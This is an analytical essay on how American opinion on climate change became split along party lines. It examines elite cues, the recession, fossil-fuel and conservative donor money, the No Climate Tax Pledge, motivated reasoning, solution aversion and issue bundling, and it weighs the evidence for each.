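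Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, tested the role of attention by comparing climate change with evolution. Scientists agree about both, and American conservatives are more likely than liberals to doubt both, but politicians and journalists seldom present evolution as a contest between parties. If conservatives' doubts came from a general distrust of science, following the news should be related to both doubts in the same way. Tesler found that news consumption was perhaps the strongest predictor of conservatives' scepticism about climate change but had no influence on their rejection of evolution. In comparisons across periods and countries, and in an experiment, he also found that opinion about global warming changed with the prevalence of ideological cues. His results are stronger evidence for cues than Guber's, because a general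 dislike of science or a habit of overrating one's own knowledge would probably have produced the same pattern for evolution.

### Changing only the party label

Other experimenters have kept a policy the same and changed only who proposes it. Van Boven and Sherman (2021) review several of these studies in *Elite influence on public attitudes about climate policy*. Democrats and Republicans both gave a climate policy more support when it came from their own party's politicians. This was true of cap-and-trade, which progressives have tended to favour, and of a carbon tax whose revenue the government would hand back, which conservatives have tended to favour because it doesn't enlarge the government.

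One of the experiments used real endorsements from a 2016 vote in Washington State on a carbon tax, which had supporters and opponents on both the left and the right. Some participants saw a version in which Democrats supported the tax and Republicans opposed it, while others saw the reverse. Democratic participants liked the tax more than Republican ones in both versions, but the difference was larger in the first. Participants who knew more about climate policy responded more strongly to which party supported the tax, which is some evidence against the theory that people rely on politicians only because they lack information.

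Van Boven and Sherman think cues work by telling people what others in their party believe. Participants in some of the experiments also guessed how much the average Democrat and Republican would support the policy. They exaggerated how strongly each party's supporters would oppose the other party's proposals. Once the analysis took these guesses into account, the labels no longer had a significant effect. This evidence is only correlational, and someone who dislikes a policy may assume that fellow party members dislike it too.

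In these studies, people's support for a policy depended more on what they thought their own party believed than on what they thought the other party believed. Merkley and Stecula put more weight on the other party. The two results are compatible if people assume that the parties disagree about everything. A Republican who hears only Democrats talk about climate change may infer that Republican leaders disagree with them. What looks like a reaction against Democrats would then be partly a guess about what Republican leaders think, and those leaders could correct it with a clear statement. In an Australian experiment, Green and conservative voters moved closer together on an emissions trading plan after learning that leaders of both main parties supported it.

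Changes in opinion on the Green New Deal, a set of proposals for clean energy and jobs, provide evidence from outside experiments. In 2018, voters in both parties supported its main components. Over the next year, as prominent Democrats such as Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez endorsed it, Republican opposition grew, most of all among Fox News viewers. This again fits both explanations, because Fox viewers probably heard a lot about Ocasio-Cortez, mostly from conservatives.

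Party cues in real news may influence people less than these experiments suggest. PoliSciData's *Real News, Weak Party Cues* summarises a 2025 study in which the political scientist Rasmus Skytte tested party cues as they appear in everyday reporting. Most people barely changed their views on policy. A party label is hard to miss in an experiment that gives only a short description with it, whereas a news story surrounds the label with other details. Small effects from each story could still add up, so Skytte's result is weaker evidence about twenty years of cues than about a single one.

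### Trump and Republican opinion

Donald Trump looks like an ideal test of whether Republicans follow their leaders, because he questions global warming, opposes efforts to limit it and receives enormous news coverage. *Elite cues and public climate attitudes* (International Political Science Review, 2025) examines his influence on Republicans' scepticism. The title of *Backlash or reinforcement?* (Sun, Shen and Kejriwal, 2025) refers to the two effects his 2017 inauguration might have had, provoking his opponents or strengthening his supporters' doubts. Stephanie Zawadzki and colleagues concluded in 2020 that electing leaders who are sceptical about climate change can alter the public's own beliefs.

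However, polls from Trump's first term don't show Republicans simply adopting his views. Quartz's *Trump has been astonishingly successful at getting Republicans to believe in climate* reports a Monmouth University survey in which 64% of Republicans believed in climate change, up from 49% in 2015. A Yale University series found that more Republicans were worried about climate change in Trump's first seven months as president than at any earlier time on record. The Monmouth survey covered only 802 adults, only some of them Republicans, but a 15-point rise is hard to dismiss as noise.

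Over the longer run, Trump seems to have done little to change how Republicans answer Gallup's question about whether the effects of warming have begun. The share of Republicans saying yes was almost the same in 2026 as in 2010, before he entered politics, while the share of Democrats saying yes had risen. Perhaps Republicans had already heard most of Trump's position from their party, while Democrats gained a new reason to disagree with it. Democratic leaders were also urging action throughout, so he can't be the only cause of the rise among Democrats. *Can presidential misinformation on climate change be corrected?* cites earlier research suggesting that presidents have much less power over public attitudes than people think.

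### Could voters have changed parties instead?

Gallup's polls can't rule out that the party gap widened because Republicans who believed in global warming left the party and sceptics joined it, but this is implausible as a full explanation. Between March 2008 and March 2009, the share of Republicans who said the effects of warming had begun fell from 42% to 32%. For departures alone to cause that drop, about 15 of every 100 Republicans would have had to leave the party within a year, all of them believers. For new members alone to cause it, about 31 sceptics would have had to join for every 100 existing Republicans.

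The experiments provide firmer evidence that cues can change opinions. Participants already had a party and saw a randomly assigned label, so the label must have caused the difference in their answers. But the experiments don't show how much of the national split came from cues, and some voters surely did choose a party that suited their views.

### How much did the recession matter?

Belief in global warming fell just as the United States went through its worst recession in decades. *Economic Conditions and Public Opinion on Climate Change*, a review of the research, argues that concern about the climate rises and falls with the economy, because people with urgent money worries adjust their other opinions to match. Guber's Gallup data offer some support, since worry about air and water pollution fell alongside worry about global warming between 2007 and 2010. Hostility to Gore would not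 obviously make people less worried about dirty rivers, and neither would the emails hacked from British climate researchers in 2009, which sceptics presented as proof of manipulated data. Guber therefore looks for a broader cause, and the recession is an obvious candidate. It would also help explain why belief fell by about 6 points among Democrats.

Anthony Leiserowitz of Yale and Matto Mildenberger tested the idea by interviewing the same 1,043 people more than once. According to the summary in NCEL's *Policy Update*, a briefing for state legislators, people in places where the economy got worse were no more likely to change their beliefs about the climate or their support for climate policy. Changes in belief between 2008 and 2011 did correlate strongly with changes in the environmental voting record of the person's representative in Congress. But comparing places can miss an effect that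 reaches everyone, because even people with secure jobs in prosperous towns saw the bank failures on television.

*Do opinions regarding climate change adjust to economic conditions?* (2021), which used a much larger panel, may help reconcile the two sides. It found that the state of the economy had a meaningful effect on climate beliefs only among people in the labour force, who had the most to gain or lose. A survey that averages them with retired people and others outside the labour force could easily show no effect. Leiserowitz also separates belief from attention. He predicted in E&E News' *Skepticism soared during the last recession. Will it again?* that in a later downturn people would keep their opinions on climate but think about the economy more.

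The recession explains the general fall in belief better than it explains the gap between the parties. Belief fell by about 13 points among Republicans between 2008 and 2010, roughly twice as much as among Democrats. If the recession affected both parties equally, it could account for at most about half of the Republican fall. The gap was already wide in March 2008, when the recession had just begun, and it has continued to grow long after the recovery.

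### Did politicians follow voters?

Politicians need votes, so influence can also run from the public to its leaders. In another review, Sherman and Van Boven describe influence in both directions. The correlation between people's beliefs and their representative's voting record is therefore ambiguous, because the representative might have persuaded voters or changed position to match theirs. Many districts also replaced a Democrat with a Republican in the 2010 election, so some voting records changed because voters had elected someone else.

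For the 1990s the evidence favours leaders, since members of Congress divided over the environment a few years before their voters did. Later on, Republican politicians don't seem to have copied the typical Republican voter either. In large surveys in 2014 and 2016 that Van Boven and Sherman describe, most Republicans agreed that climate change was happening and that human activity caused it, at a time when Republican politicians widely opposed climate policy. (Agreement is lower when pollsters make people choose between human and natural causes, as Gallup does.)

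But Republican politicians may have been listening to a narrower group, the conservatives who have a large say in Republican primaries. In 2015, Guber reports, four in ten conservative Republicans told Gallup that the effects of global warming would never happen. Scepticism about climate change had become a test for candidates in the primaries by 2010, and members of Congress who had helped to create it could no longer abandon it without risking their seats. Leaders probably moved before voters did in the 1990s, but by the time of the Tea Party, pressure from their most committed voters was also keeping them sceptical.

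## How much did organised money do?

Donors and companies probably widened the partisan split on climate change and made it harder to reverse, but there is little evidence that they started it. If many voters took their views from politicians, something else must have changed the politicians' positions, and environmentalists often blame money from fossil-fuel companies and wealthy conservatives. Donors can influence a party by funding think tanks that supply politicians with arguments, hiring lobbyists, backing challengers in party primaries, and asking candidates to sign pledges.

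Koch Industries, a privately owned company in Kansas that began in oil, is one of the most studied of these donors. Gibson and Brulle (2024), in *Koch and Climate Obstruction*, count about 32 organisations that its executives control, and the executives' foundations also finance hundreds of others. The company opposed President Clinton's energy tax in 1993, and in 1997 Koch money went to a think tank's "Global Warming Project". In 2009 and 2010 Americans for Prosperity, an advocacy group that the company's co-owner David Koch helped found, held 80 events against climate legislation. Koch worked against climate policy for many years, but that doesn't show that Republicans would otherwise have supported it.

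### Think tanks and the supply of arguments

Peter Jacques, Riley Dunlap and Mark Freeman found 141 English-language books from 1972 to 2005 that questioned environmental problems. Of these, 130 came from a conservative think tank or from an author with ties to one. *Naming the Problem* (Skocpol 2013) compares the growing number of books with votes in Congress, using the League of Conservation Voters' scores for how often members vote its way. The gap between the average Democrat's score and the average Republican's was 13.5 points in 1980, 29 in 1990 and 63.5 in 2000. The number of books also rose steeply in the 1990s.

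Theda Skocpol, a political scientist at Harvard, treats the books as a sign of a larger, well-funded campaign, without claiming that the books themselves changed the votes. Their authors also wrote newspaper articles and appeared on television. But the Republicans who won the House in 1994 had other reasons to oppose regulation, and think tanks may have published more because the party had become more receptive.

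The best-known estimate of these groups' resources comes from a 2014 study of 91 conservative organisations by the sociologist Robert Brulle. Their combined income averaged just over $900 million a year, according to Scientific American's *How Money Changes Climate Debate*. Brulle traced nearly $560 million in grants to them from 140 foundations between 2003 and 2010, or about $70 million a year. Neither total shows how much went to climate work, because groups such as the American Enterprise Institute and the Heritage Foundation also work on taxes, defence and health care. Many of the groups and their donors are also libertarian and would probably have opposed new government powers over energy even without money from oil companies.

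In *Corporate funding and ideological polarization about climate change*, Farrell (2015) mapped 4,556 people with ties to 164 organisations that had expressed scepticism about climate change. He then used software to find common themes in 40,785 of the organisations' texts from 1993 to 2013, including press releases, articles and policy statements. To represent corporate donors, he chose ExxonMobil and the Koch family foundations, which earlier research had identified as among the most influential, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why some Americans remain skeptical about climate change*. The groups with corporate funding tended to share messages and to cast doubt on the scientific consensus. Those without it formed no such network, according to the summary in *Scientific Consensus and Corporate Influence* (2015).

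Farrell interprets this as evidence that corporate money influenced what the groups wrote. However, ExxonMobil and the Kochs may have chosen to fund groups that already wrote such things, or large and well-connected groups may have found it easier to raise money and to coordinate. A stronger test would follow each group's writing before and after its first corporate grant and compare it with that of similar groups that never received one. Good data for such tests are scarce. *Computer-assisted classification of contrarian claims about climate change* later compared think tanks' claims with their funding, but had only 14 observations because of gaps in the records.

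Donors also can't be sure that the research they fund will reach the conclusion they might prefer. The Charles Koch Foundation supported a review of temperature records by the physicist Richard Muller, who had doubted earlier work on warming. In 2012 he announced that the planet was warming and that humans were almost entirely to blame.

Think tanks' arguments could reach voters through television at no further cost to donors. Skocpol cites Frederick Mayer's research on Fox News broadcasts in February 2007, when a major UN climate report appeared and Al Gore's film won two Oscars. Fox's first item on the UN report simply described it. Later that evening the channel featured dissenting scientists, and five days later a spokesman for the Competitive Enterprise Institute, the think tank whose "Global Warming Project" had received Koch money, described Gore as part of an intolerant left. Fox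 ran 39 stories on climate change in 2006 and 190 in 2007. Republican scepticism rose sharply over the same period. Fox's executives decided how often to use the guests and arguments that the think tank could supply.

### The pledge against climate taxes

In July 2008, two months after John McCain promised a cap on emissions, Americans for Prosperity began asking politicians to sign its No Climate Tax Pledge. Signers promised to oppose any climate legislation that included "a net increase in government revenue". The first to sign was Senator Pat Roberts of Kansas, according to ThinkProgress' *What Would Happen If Candidates And Elected Officials Were Asked To Sign*.

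By the end of 2010, more than 530 local, state and national officeholders had signed the pledge, according to Inside Climate News' *Tax Pledge Adds Another Political Hurdle to U.S. Climate Action*. They included all ten House Republican leaders but no Democrat in either chamber of Congress. The table also includes a 2013 count from the Investigative Reporting Workshop at American University, as cited by Grist, and a 2015 count by the Tax Policy Center, a research group in Washington.

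| Date | Signers in Congress | Other signers or total | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2008 | Roberts, the first signer | – | ThinkProgress |
| Late 2010 | At least 153 representatives and 20 senators in the incoming Congress | More than 530 officials in total | Inside Climate News |
| 2013 | More than a third of representatives and a quarter of senators | 411 current office-holders and politicians in total | Grist |
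| 2015 | About 140 representatives and 26 senators | 8 governors and hundreds of state legislators | Tax Policy Center |

These counts used different methods, and some signers left office, so the lower total in 2013 doesn't mean politicians withdrew their promises. Newly elected members were especially likely to have signed. Of the 85 Republicans who entered the House after the 2010 election, 76 had signed, and 57 of those 76 had received contributions from Koch Industries' political action committee, by the Workshop's count.

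The pledge bans less than its name suggests. A signer could vote for a carbon tax if the government returned all the money through tax cuts, and the Tax Policy Center points out that most carbon tax plans would return at least some of it. James Valvo, who handled government affairs for Americans for Prosperity, said the pledge took no position on climate science. The John Locke Foundation, a conservative think tank, thought the wording was too weak because signers could still support a cap-and-trade bill that gave permits away instead of selling them.

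Most signers would probably have opposed a cap anyway. The gap between the parties' environmental votes had passed 60 points by 2000, eight years before the pledge existed. But a signature could make it risky for a politician to change position later, because a primary opponent could quote it. Americans for Prosperity also tracked later votes. In July 2018 it told House members it would score them on a resolution against a carbon tax, according to its *AFP Applauds House Lawmakers for Supporting Resolution Expressing Economic Harms* (2018). Carlos Curbelo, a Florida Republican, was expected to introduce a carbon tax bill the following week.

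### Why Senate Republicans refused to bargain

The 2009 climate bill's failure in the Senate is easy to explain because Democrats were divided over it. Legal Planet's *The Death of Climate Legislation Revisited* (2013) also notes that bills normally fail in the American system. Skocpol tries to answer the narrower question of why no Republican senator would support even the weaker versions that came later. Republican leaders wanted to deny Barack Obama any victory, but senators often ignore their leaders.

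Skocpol argues that the Tea Party put pressure on Republicans from two directions. Ordinary conservatives formed about 900 local groups, protested at politicians' public meetings and voted in primaries. National organisations with rich donors, such as FreedomWorks and Americans for Prosperity, encouraged the protests, and political committees could spend large sums supporting challengers. Skocpol had studied the movement with Vanessa Williamson, interviewing activists and attending local meetings, so she has good evidence that both kinds of pressure existed, but she doesn't measure how much each contributed.

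Several well-known Republicans lost nomination contests in 2010. Mike Castle of Delaware, who had voted for the climate bill in the House, lost a Senate primary to Christine O'Donnell, a little-known candidate with Tea Party support. Senator Bob Bennett of Utah also lost the nomination. McCain faced a challenge from a conservative radio host and stopped cooperating on climate bills. Nineteen of twenty serious Republican challengers for Senate seats that year said that climate science was inconclusive or wrong.

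It is hard to know how many of these defeats had to do with climate. Bob Inglis of South Carolina is often cited as a Republican who lost his seat over climate, and *The Case for Climate Action*, a report by the Senate Democrats' Special Committee on the Climate Crisis, presents him as an early victim of fossil-fuel industry money. Inglis accepted climate science, but he had voted against the 2009 climate bill, and he had also angered conservatives by voting for the 2008 bank bailout, as had Bennett. Of the eight House Republicans who voted for the climate bill, only Castle lost a primary in 2010. Still, the threat could have worked without many defeats, because a politician who saw Castle lose might not want to take the same risk.

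The Senate Democrats also blame *Citizens United*, the Supreme Court decision of January 2010 that let companies spend without limit on independent political advertising. The decision helped create super PACs, which donors on both sides of the AI debate now fund. It may have made primary challenges a more serious threat, but it came seven months after nearly all House Republicans voted against the climate bill.

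Money and protests also didn't decide every vote. The same activists and many of the same donors opposed Obama's health-care bill, which passed in March 2010. Climate legislation was easier to block because Democrats were less united behind it.

### Did environmentalists have as much money?

Skocpol gives conservative donors a large role, but the bill's supporters had rich donors too. In April 2011 Matthew Nisbet, a communication researcher at American University, claimed that environmental groups had "closed the financial gap" with their opponents. The press release, *In cap and trade fight, environmentalists had spending edge over opponents* (2011), said that the campaign for cap-and-trade may have been the best-financed political cause in history.

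A later edition, Nisbet (2011), in *Climate Shift*, says only that the gap appeared to have narrowed. It gives these figures for 2009:

| | Environmental groups | Conservative groups and industry associations |
|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | $1.7 billion | $907 million |
| Estimated spending on climate and energy | $394 million | $259 million |
| Lobbying by each side's wider network, on all issues | $229 million | $272 million |

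The $907 million is close to Brulle's figure by coincidence, since Nisbet studied a different set of organisations for a single year.

Brulle, who had reviewed the report before publication, withdrew his name from it because he thought Nisbet's own data contradicted the claim about the financial gap (Grist, 2011). He read the data as showing that environmentalists' opponents had outspent them by at least four to one on advertising and ten to one on elections. Another critic, Thomas Webler, objected that environmental groups do much besides work on climate, so their total resources are a poor measure of their spending on climate. The lobbying figures have a similar problem, because companies on both sides also lobbied on matters unrelated to climate, as Pacific Standard's *Placing the Blame for Death of Cap-and-Trade* points out.

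The two sides disagree less about total spending than about which spending matters. Brulle estimated that environmentalists spent more overall than their opponents, but Skocpol quotes him as saying that environmentalists spent hardly anything on politics, while their opponents spent everything on it. Nisbet's own numbers partly support him. Only 19% of the environmental groups' climate spending came from organisations that could lobby without limit, compared with about two-thirds of their opponents' spending. If those shares are right, the environmental groups could spend about $75 million freely on lobbying, and their opponents could spend about $173 million.

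But some of the critics' figures are weak evidence about the bill. The ten-to-one ratio covers independent spending on the 2010 elections, but the Senate had given up on the bill by that July, so only the expectation of such spending could have influenced senators. Environmentalists also spent heavily on advertising. Gore's campaign group spent $34 million on it in 2009, though this was far below its goal of $100 million a year. Nisbet reports that a coal industry coalition used Gore's goal to raise money from its members, which helped it spend $31 million on its own advertising.

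Nisbet also reports that nine foundations supporting action on climate gave $368 million for climate and energy work from 2008 to 2010, more than ten times what the Koch foundations gave to all conservative organisations from 2005 to 2009. This comparison is misleading because it leaves out other conservative foundations. Brulle's 140 foundations gave about $70 million a year, compared with about $123 million a year from Nisbet's nine, a much smaller gap that still favours the environmentalists.

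Business was divided as well. Six of the world's 15 largest listed companies supported cap-and-trade, including General Electric, Shell and BP, while ExxonMobil, Koch Industries and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce led the opposition. If Republicans had simply followed corporate money, we would expect more of them to have voted for the bill. Their limited support fits Grist's reading of Skocpol, that a network of ideological billionaires had replaced business as the strongest influence on the party, but it also fits a simpler explanation, that Republican voters and politicians already disliked the policy.

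### Cause, amplifier or consequence

Fossil-fuel companies have long given more to Republicans than to Democrats, and the difference has grown. According to OpenSecrets, a group that tracks American campaign finance, the Republican share of the oil and gas industry's political contributions rose from about three-fifths in the early 1990s to about four-fifths in the early 2000s and close to nine-tenths in 2012. Figures cited by the Society of Environmental Journalists show that Koch Industries and its employees gave about 90% of their contributions to members of the 2011 House energy committee to Republicans ($279,500, compared with $32,000 to Democrats).

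The political split probably caused much of this change. Companies tend to give to politicians who already agree with them and to those who run the relevant committees. In the early 1990s, some Democrats supported the oil industry and their party controlled the House, so the industry had reasons to give to both parties. After Republicans won the House and the parties' votes diverged, it had less reason to give to Democrats. Its contributions may also have reinforced the split by helping Republican allies stay in office.

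The argument that money started the partisan split over climate rests mainly on the think tanks of the 1990s, because super PACs and the climate tax pledge came too late to have caused it. Funding for climate scepticism and Republican opposition to environmental laws grew in the same years, and no study has separated their effects. Other issues, such as immigration, also divided the parties without an industry like oil driving the split. The parties might therefore have divided over climate even if oil companies had not funded scepticism, though perhaps later or less sharply.

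The case that money amplified the split is stronger. Donors paid for groups that repeated sceptical arguments for two decades, and *The ideological divide and climate change opinion* likewise concludes that such institutional forces made an existing divide worse. Money may have mattered most in the Senate in 2009 and 2010. Democrats had few votes to spare, so a handful of Republicans could have made up for the loss of Democrats from coal states. Donors who wanted to stop the climate bill needed only to help keep those few Republicans from voting for it, which didn't require changing the party's position.

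## How did a view on climate become a mark of political identity?

A view on climate became a mark of political identity once people could use it to judge, fairly reliably, which side someone was on. A person could then lose friends by holding a view their own side rejected, though one person's view had almost no effect on the climate. This explanation fits the surveys, but differences in which sources people trust and dislike of the proposed remedies can explain much of the same evidence.

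Gallup's figures give a rough idea of how much better a view on climate now predicts a person's party. In a group with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, someone who said in 1997 that the effects of global warming had begun was as likely to be a Republican as a Democrat. The chance that such a person was a Democrat rose to 64% by 2008 and 75% by 2026. Few other subjects divide the parties as much. When Pew asked in 2023 about 21 possible priorities for the president and Congress, the party gap was widest on protecting the environment (47 points) and dealing with climate change (46 points), about ten points wider than on anything else. In Science News' *Climate skepticism not rooted in science illiteracy*, the sociologist Aaron McCright compared the cultural impact of climate change to that of abortion.

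### Why agreeing with friends can be sensible

Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy*, give the example of a conservative oil refinery worker in Oklahoma City, whose coworkers might well shun him if he told them he was anxious about climate change. An English professor in Boston could expect much the same if she told her colleagues that the scientific consensus was a hoax.

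One person can do little about the climate alone. Suppose a good climate policy would be worth $10,000 to a refinery worker over his lifetime, and his opinion has a one-in-a-million chance of deciding whether the country adopts it. Changing his mind is then worth about one cent to him, and he would lose far more if it ended a friendship. The same is true of his coworkers, so each of them can act sensibly while the country ignores a danger. Kahan and colleagues call this a tragedy of the commons, after the shared pasture that herders ruin because each gains by adding one more animal.

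But the worker could protect his friendships by keeping his worries to himself, so the argument explains what people say better than what they believe. To explain beliefs, Kahan and colleagues draw on older research into motivated reasoning, in which people unconsciously seek and accept information that supports a conclusion they want to reach. Someone who wants to stay on good terms with friends might come to find their arguments convincing. The researchers call this their best provisional understanding and say it needs experimental tests.

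People also often misjudge what others think. In the survey data in *Can homophily explain public underestimation of climate policy support?* (2026), every demographic group underestimates Americans' support for climate policies by more than 20 points on average. Republicans and regular Fox News viewers are furthest off, by 25 to 40 points depending on the policy. A Republican who favours a carbon tax may therefore stay silent because he thinks his view is rarer than it is, and others may then make the same mistake because they don't hear him. These estimates concern Americans in general, though, and the refinery worker may judge his own coworkers' opinions quite accurately.

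### Does knowing more science narrow the divide?

If people doubted climate change because they found the science difficult, those who understood science best should worry most. Kahan and colleagues tested this with a nationally representative sample of 1,540 American adults, who rated the risk from climate change from 0 (no risk) to 10 (extreme risk). Participants also answered basic science questions, such as whether electrons are smaller than atoms, and were given 14 math problems. In one, they had to work out the price of a ball from the total price of a bat and a ball and the difference between the two prices.

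People who scored higher on science knowledge and mathematical skill were slightly less worried about climate change. Concern had a correlation of −0.05 with science knowledge and −0.09 with mathematical skill, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no relationship.

The researchers then compared people by worldview, using questions about equality and about how far government should limit individual choices. "Hierarchical individualists", who accept differences in social rank and dislike government interference, rated the risk at 3.15 on average. "Egalitarian communitarians", who hold the opposite views, rated it at 7.4. Egalitarians who scored higher on the science and mathematics questions tended to be more concerned (a correlation of 0.08), while individualists who scored higher tended to be less concerned (−0.12). The two groups were therefore furthest apart among the people best able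 to follow the evidence. The gap also widened with higher scores when the researchers asked about nuclear power.

This result counts against the hope that better science education alone would bring the two sides together. It is often cited as proof that teaching people science makes the divide worse, but the survey can't show that because it did not follow anyone as they learned. Squaring the correlations shows that the scores accounted for only about 1% of the variation in concern within each group. Most of the 4.25-point difference between the groups was there regardless of how people scored.

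The divide also isn't exactly a party gap. The average hierarchical individualist was an independent who leaned Republican and called himself slightly conservative. Yet the two groups differed more than party and ideology would predict even for conservative Republicans and liberal Democrats. Some of that difference may arise because the comparison leaves out everyone who scored high on one worldview scale and low on the other. Still, McCright and Dunlap found a similar pattern between the parties, with a wider gap among college graduates than among people without a degree.

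The political scientists James Druckman and Mary McGrath raised a more basic objection in *The evidence for motivated reasoning in climate change preference formation* (2019). They accept that knowledgeable people are often further apart in their views, but point out that people who sincerely want the truth would drift apart too if they trusted different sources. Most studies offer no way to distinguish these people from motivated reasoners.

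To see why, suppose that Anna and Ben both start out 50% sure that humans are the main cause of warming. Anna believes that scientific panels are right nine times out of ten, while Ben believes they are right only half the time. If a panel concludes that humans are the main cause, Anna should become 90% sure and Ben should stay at 50%. If a second, independent panel agrees, Anna should be about 99% sure and Ben should still be at 50%. The gap between them grows from 40 points to 49 as they read more, although neither has distorted the evidence to suit a group. People who know a lot of science have probably read more such reports, and this alone could put them further apart.

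Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, designed an experiment to get around this problem. Participants first answered a factual question with a number they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. They then saw a message saying that the truth was higher or lower than their number, from a source that either always told the truth or always lied, and estimated the chance that the source was the truthful one. Since they had called both directions equally likely, the message gave them no reason to trust the source more or less, whatever they had believed beforehand. Even so, participants trusted messages more when the content suited their party, on climate change as well as on subjects such as crime and immigration. About a year later, Thaler repeated the experiment with 1,050 people, having published his plan in advance, and found the same pattern.

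So some motivated reasoning about climate does occur, but Druckman and McGrath's objection limits how much of the divide we can attribute to it. Thaler's experiment also does not show why participants favour a conclusion. They might do so because their friends share it, or because the alternative would justify a tax.

Kahan and colleagues recommend messengers from many backgrounds, so that accepting the science does not seem to threaten any group's values. This advice also makes sense if people simply trust different sources. In that case, a respected conservative who explains the science should be able to keep persuading other conservatives. But if identity is the problem, they may decide that the messenger is no longer one of them and stop listening.

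### Disliking the remedy

Some people may doubt a problem because they dislike the proposed solutions. *Solution Aversion* (Campbell and Kay, 2014) tested this idea in four studies. In the best-known experiment, Democrats and Republicans read a statement that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees this century, and then a proposed remedy. Some read about regulation, such as a carbon tax, and others about a market remedy, such as new green technology. Participants then said how much they believed the forecast.

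When a statement about rising temperatures was paired with a market remedy, 55% of Republicans said that temperatures would rise at least as much as it claimed, according to Duke Today's *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions* (2014). When the remedy was regulation, 22% did. The choice of remedy made no difference to Democrats, but liberals reacted similarly on crime. When the proposed answer to violent home break-ins was looser gun laws, people who favoured gun control were more likely to play down how often such break-ins happen.

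The 33-point difference among Republicans is large, but it comes from a small sample. The experiments had between 120 and 188 participants each. If half of those in the climate experiment were Republicans, split evenly between the two remedies, each percentage is based on 30 to 47 people, and the true difference could be anywhere from about 10 points to more than 50. The researchers said larger samples would give a clearer picture. Some Republicans may also have used the question about temperatures to object to the tax, without doubting the forecast much.

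Solution aversion doesn't require a group. Campbell told VICE News that the effect depends on personal ideology, not party membership, so a Republican with no political friends should show it too. Solution aversion may also explain part of Kahan's result. One statement used to measure individualism was that government should limit people's choices so that they don't get in the way of what is good for society. Someone who rejects that statement will probably also dislike limits on emissions, and may doubt the danger of climate change for that reason, without thinking about coworkers.

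Surveys can't easily separate these explanations. In a survey of 433 Republicans by Van Boven, Ehret and Sherman (2018), those who believed more strongly in climate change were much more likely to support a climate policy. Belief may have led to support, but the researchers note that opposition to the policy may equally have reduced belief.

The history partly fits solution aversion. Strong Republicans moved away from the Clinton administration's position during the Kyoto debate, and Republican belief in warming fell sharply in the year both presidential candidates promised a cap. But McCain had presented his cap as a market remedy, which should have reassured Republicans if only the content of a remedy mattered. Perhaps few of them knew how it worked, or they listened to the activists who called it a climate tax. Either way, a remedy's name and reputation seem to matter as well as its design.

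### An environmental label on a light bulb

*Political Ideology Affects Energy-Efficiency Attitudes and Choices* (Gromet, Kunreuther and Larrick, 2013) found that conservatives were less in favour of investing in energy-efficient technology than liberals were, mainly because they placed less value on reducing carbon emissions. The paper then tested whether this affected what people bought, using an experiment with light bulbs that isolated the effect of a few words.

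The Christian Science Monitor's *Light bulbs and the pitfalls of 'green' marketing* describes an experiment in which researchers told 210 adults how much money a compact fluorescent bulb would save and gave each of them $2 to spend. Participants could buy an ordinary bulb for 50 cents or the fluorescent one for $1.50, and they kept the change. Without an environmental label, liberals and conservatives bought the fluorescent bulb at about the same high rate. When it was labeled "protect the environment", conservatives and even moderates were less likely to buy it.

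It is odd that the label put people off, since a shopper who cares little about emissions could ignore it. According to *Study finds political ideology impacts decision-making regarding energy-efficient products* (2013), the researchers suggested that conservatives had learned to associate such words with liberals. If so, the label had become an identity signal, and some conservatives gave up a bargain to avoid sending it. But the label might also have made them suspect that the bulb was worse, or that its makers had exaggerated the savings. In another version of the experiment, both bulbs cost the same, and conservatives and liberals alike took the efficient one. So if the label did signal identity, it put some conservatives off only when the efficient bulb cost a dollar more.

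The light-bulb result needs more replication. The later paper *Which Consumers Change Their Food Choices in Response to Carbon Footprint Labels?* found only this one earlier experiment on ideology and environmental labels in which people made real choices.

The closest larger test was about home insulation. *Planet or pocketbook?* (Forster, Kunreuther and Weber, 2021) asked 1,436 homeowners how likely they were, on a scale from 1 to 7, to seal and insulate their homes within three years. Everyone read about the financial savings. One randomly chosen group also read that the work would reduce their contribution to climate change, and another also read that it would show stewardship of the country and protect their children and grandchildren.

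| Message added to the financial savings | Effect on liberals' interest | Effect on conservatives' interest |
|---|---|---|
| Reducing climate change | Increased | None |
| Stewardship and energy independence | Increased | Increased |

Unlike the environmental label on the light bulb, the climate message did not put conservatives off. Both results could be right, because the studies differed. Participants in the light-bulb experiment spent real money, while the homeowners only stated an intention, and neighbours cannot see insulation. Earlier studies also disagree. Forster and colleagues found that environmental messages tended to reduce conservatives' interest when shown alone, but to have no effect when shown with the financial benefits. That pattern does not explain the light-bulb result, because Gromet and colleagues told participants about the savings. The safer conclusion is that environmental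 wording often fails to attract conservatives and sometimes drives them away.

The stewardship message also mentioned cleaner air and energy independence, which conservatives may value for their own sake. Its success is therefore weak evidence that renaming the same policy would be enough to win their support.

### When climate comes as part of a package

A view can also become a mark of identity because of the other causes its supporters take up. Bundling happens when a movement's groups take positions on issues largely unrelated to their original cause, often to help their allies. Voters may then treat all the positions as one package and judge climate policy by the parts they care about most.

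Bundling issues can make a view a better predictor of someone's party even if nobody changes their mind about it. Suppose a climate group has 60 Democratic members and 40 Republican ones. It endorses a more liberal immigration policy, and 15 of the Republicans leave in protest. The group is now 71% Democratic, up from 60%. People who meet its members will be more likely to assume that anyone worried about the climate is a Democrat, and the remaining Republicans will have fewer allies the next time the group considers taking a position on another issue.

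The Sierra Club, one of the country's oldest environmental organisations, decided in 1996 to take no position on immigration levels, and its members voted in 1998 to stay neutral. In April 2013, however, its board endorsed a path to citizenship for undocumented immigrants. In February 2019, Democrats introduced the Green New Deal, a resolution that combined clean energy with guarantees of jobs, health care and housing. Its supporters saw these as parts of one programme because coal and oil workers would need new jobs. Conservatives who opposed a larger role for government in health care had a new reason to oppose the resolution.

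Both examples come too late to explain the original split, because the parties' voters were already far apart on climate by 2008. One earlier alliance dates from 2006, when the Sierra Club and the United Steelworkers formed the BlueGreen Alliance to campaign together for environmental protection and jobs. Unions mostly support Democrats, so the partnership may have made the cause look more Democratic, but its subject was closely related to climate policy. Jeffrey Heninger, who wrote AI Impacts' history of environmentalism's partisanship, is unsure when environmental groups' mission creep began, so we can't tell whether it came before or after Republicans turned away.

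The evidence that combining causes affected opinion is also weak. Republicans may have turned against the Green New Deal because of the causes it combined, but prominent Democrats were endorsing it at the same time, and a party label alone can reduce support for a policy.

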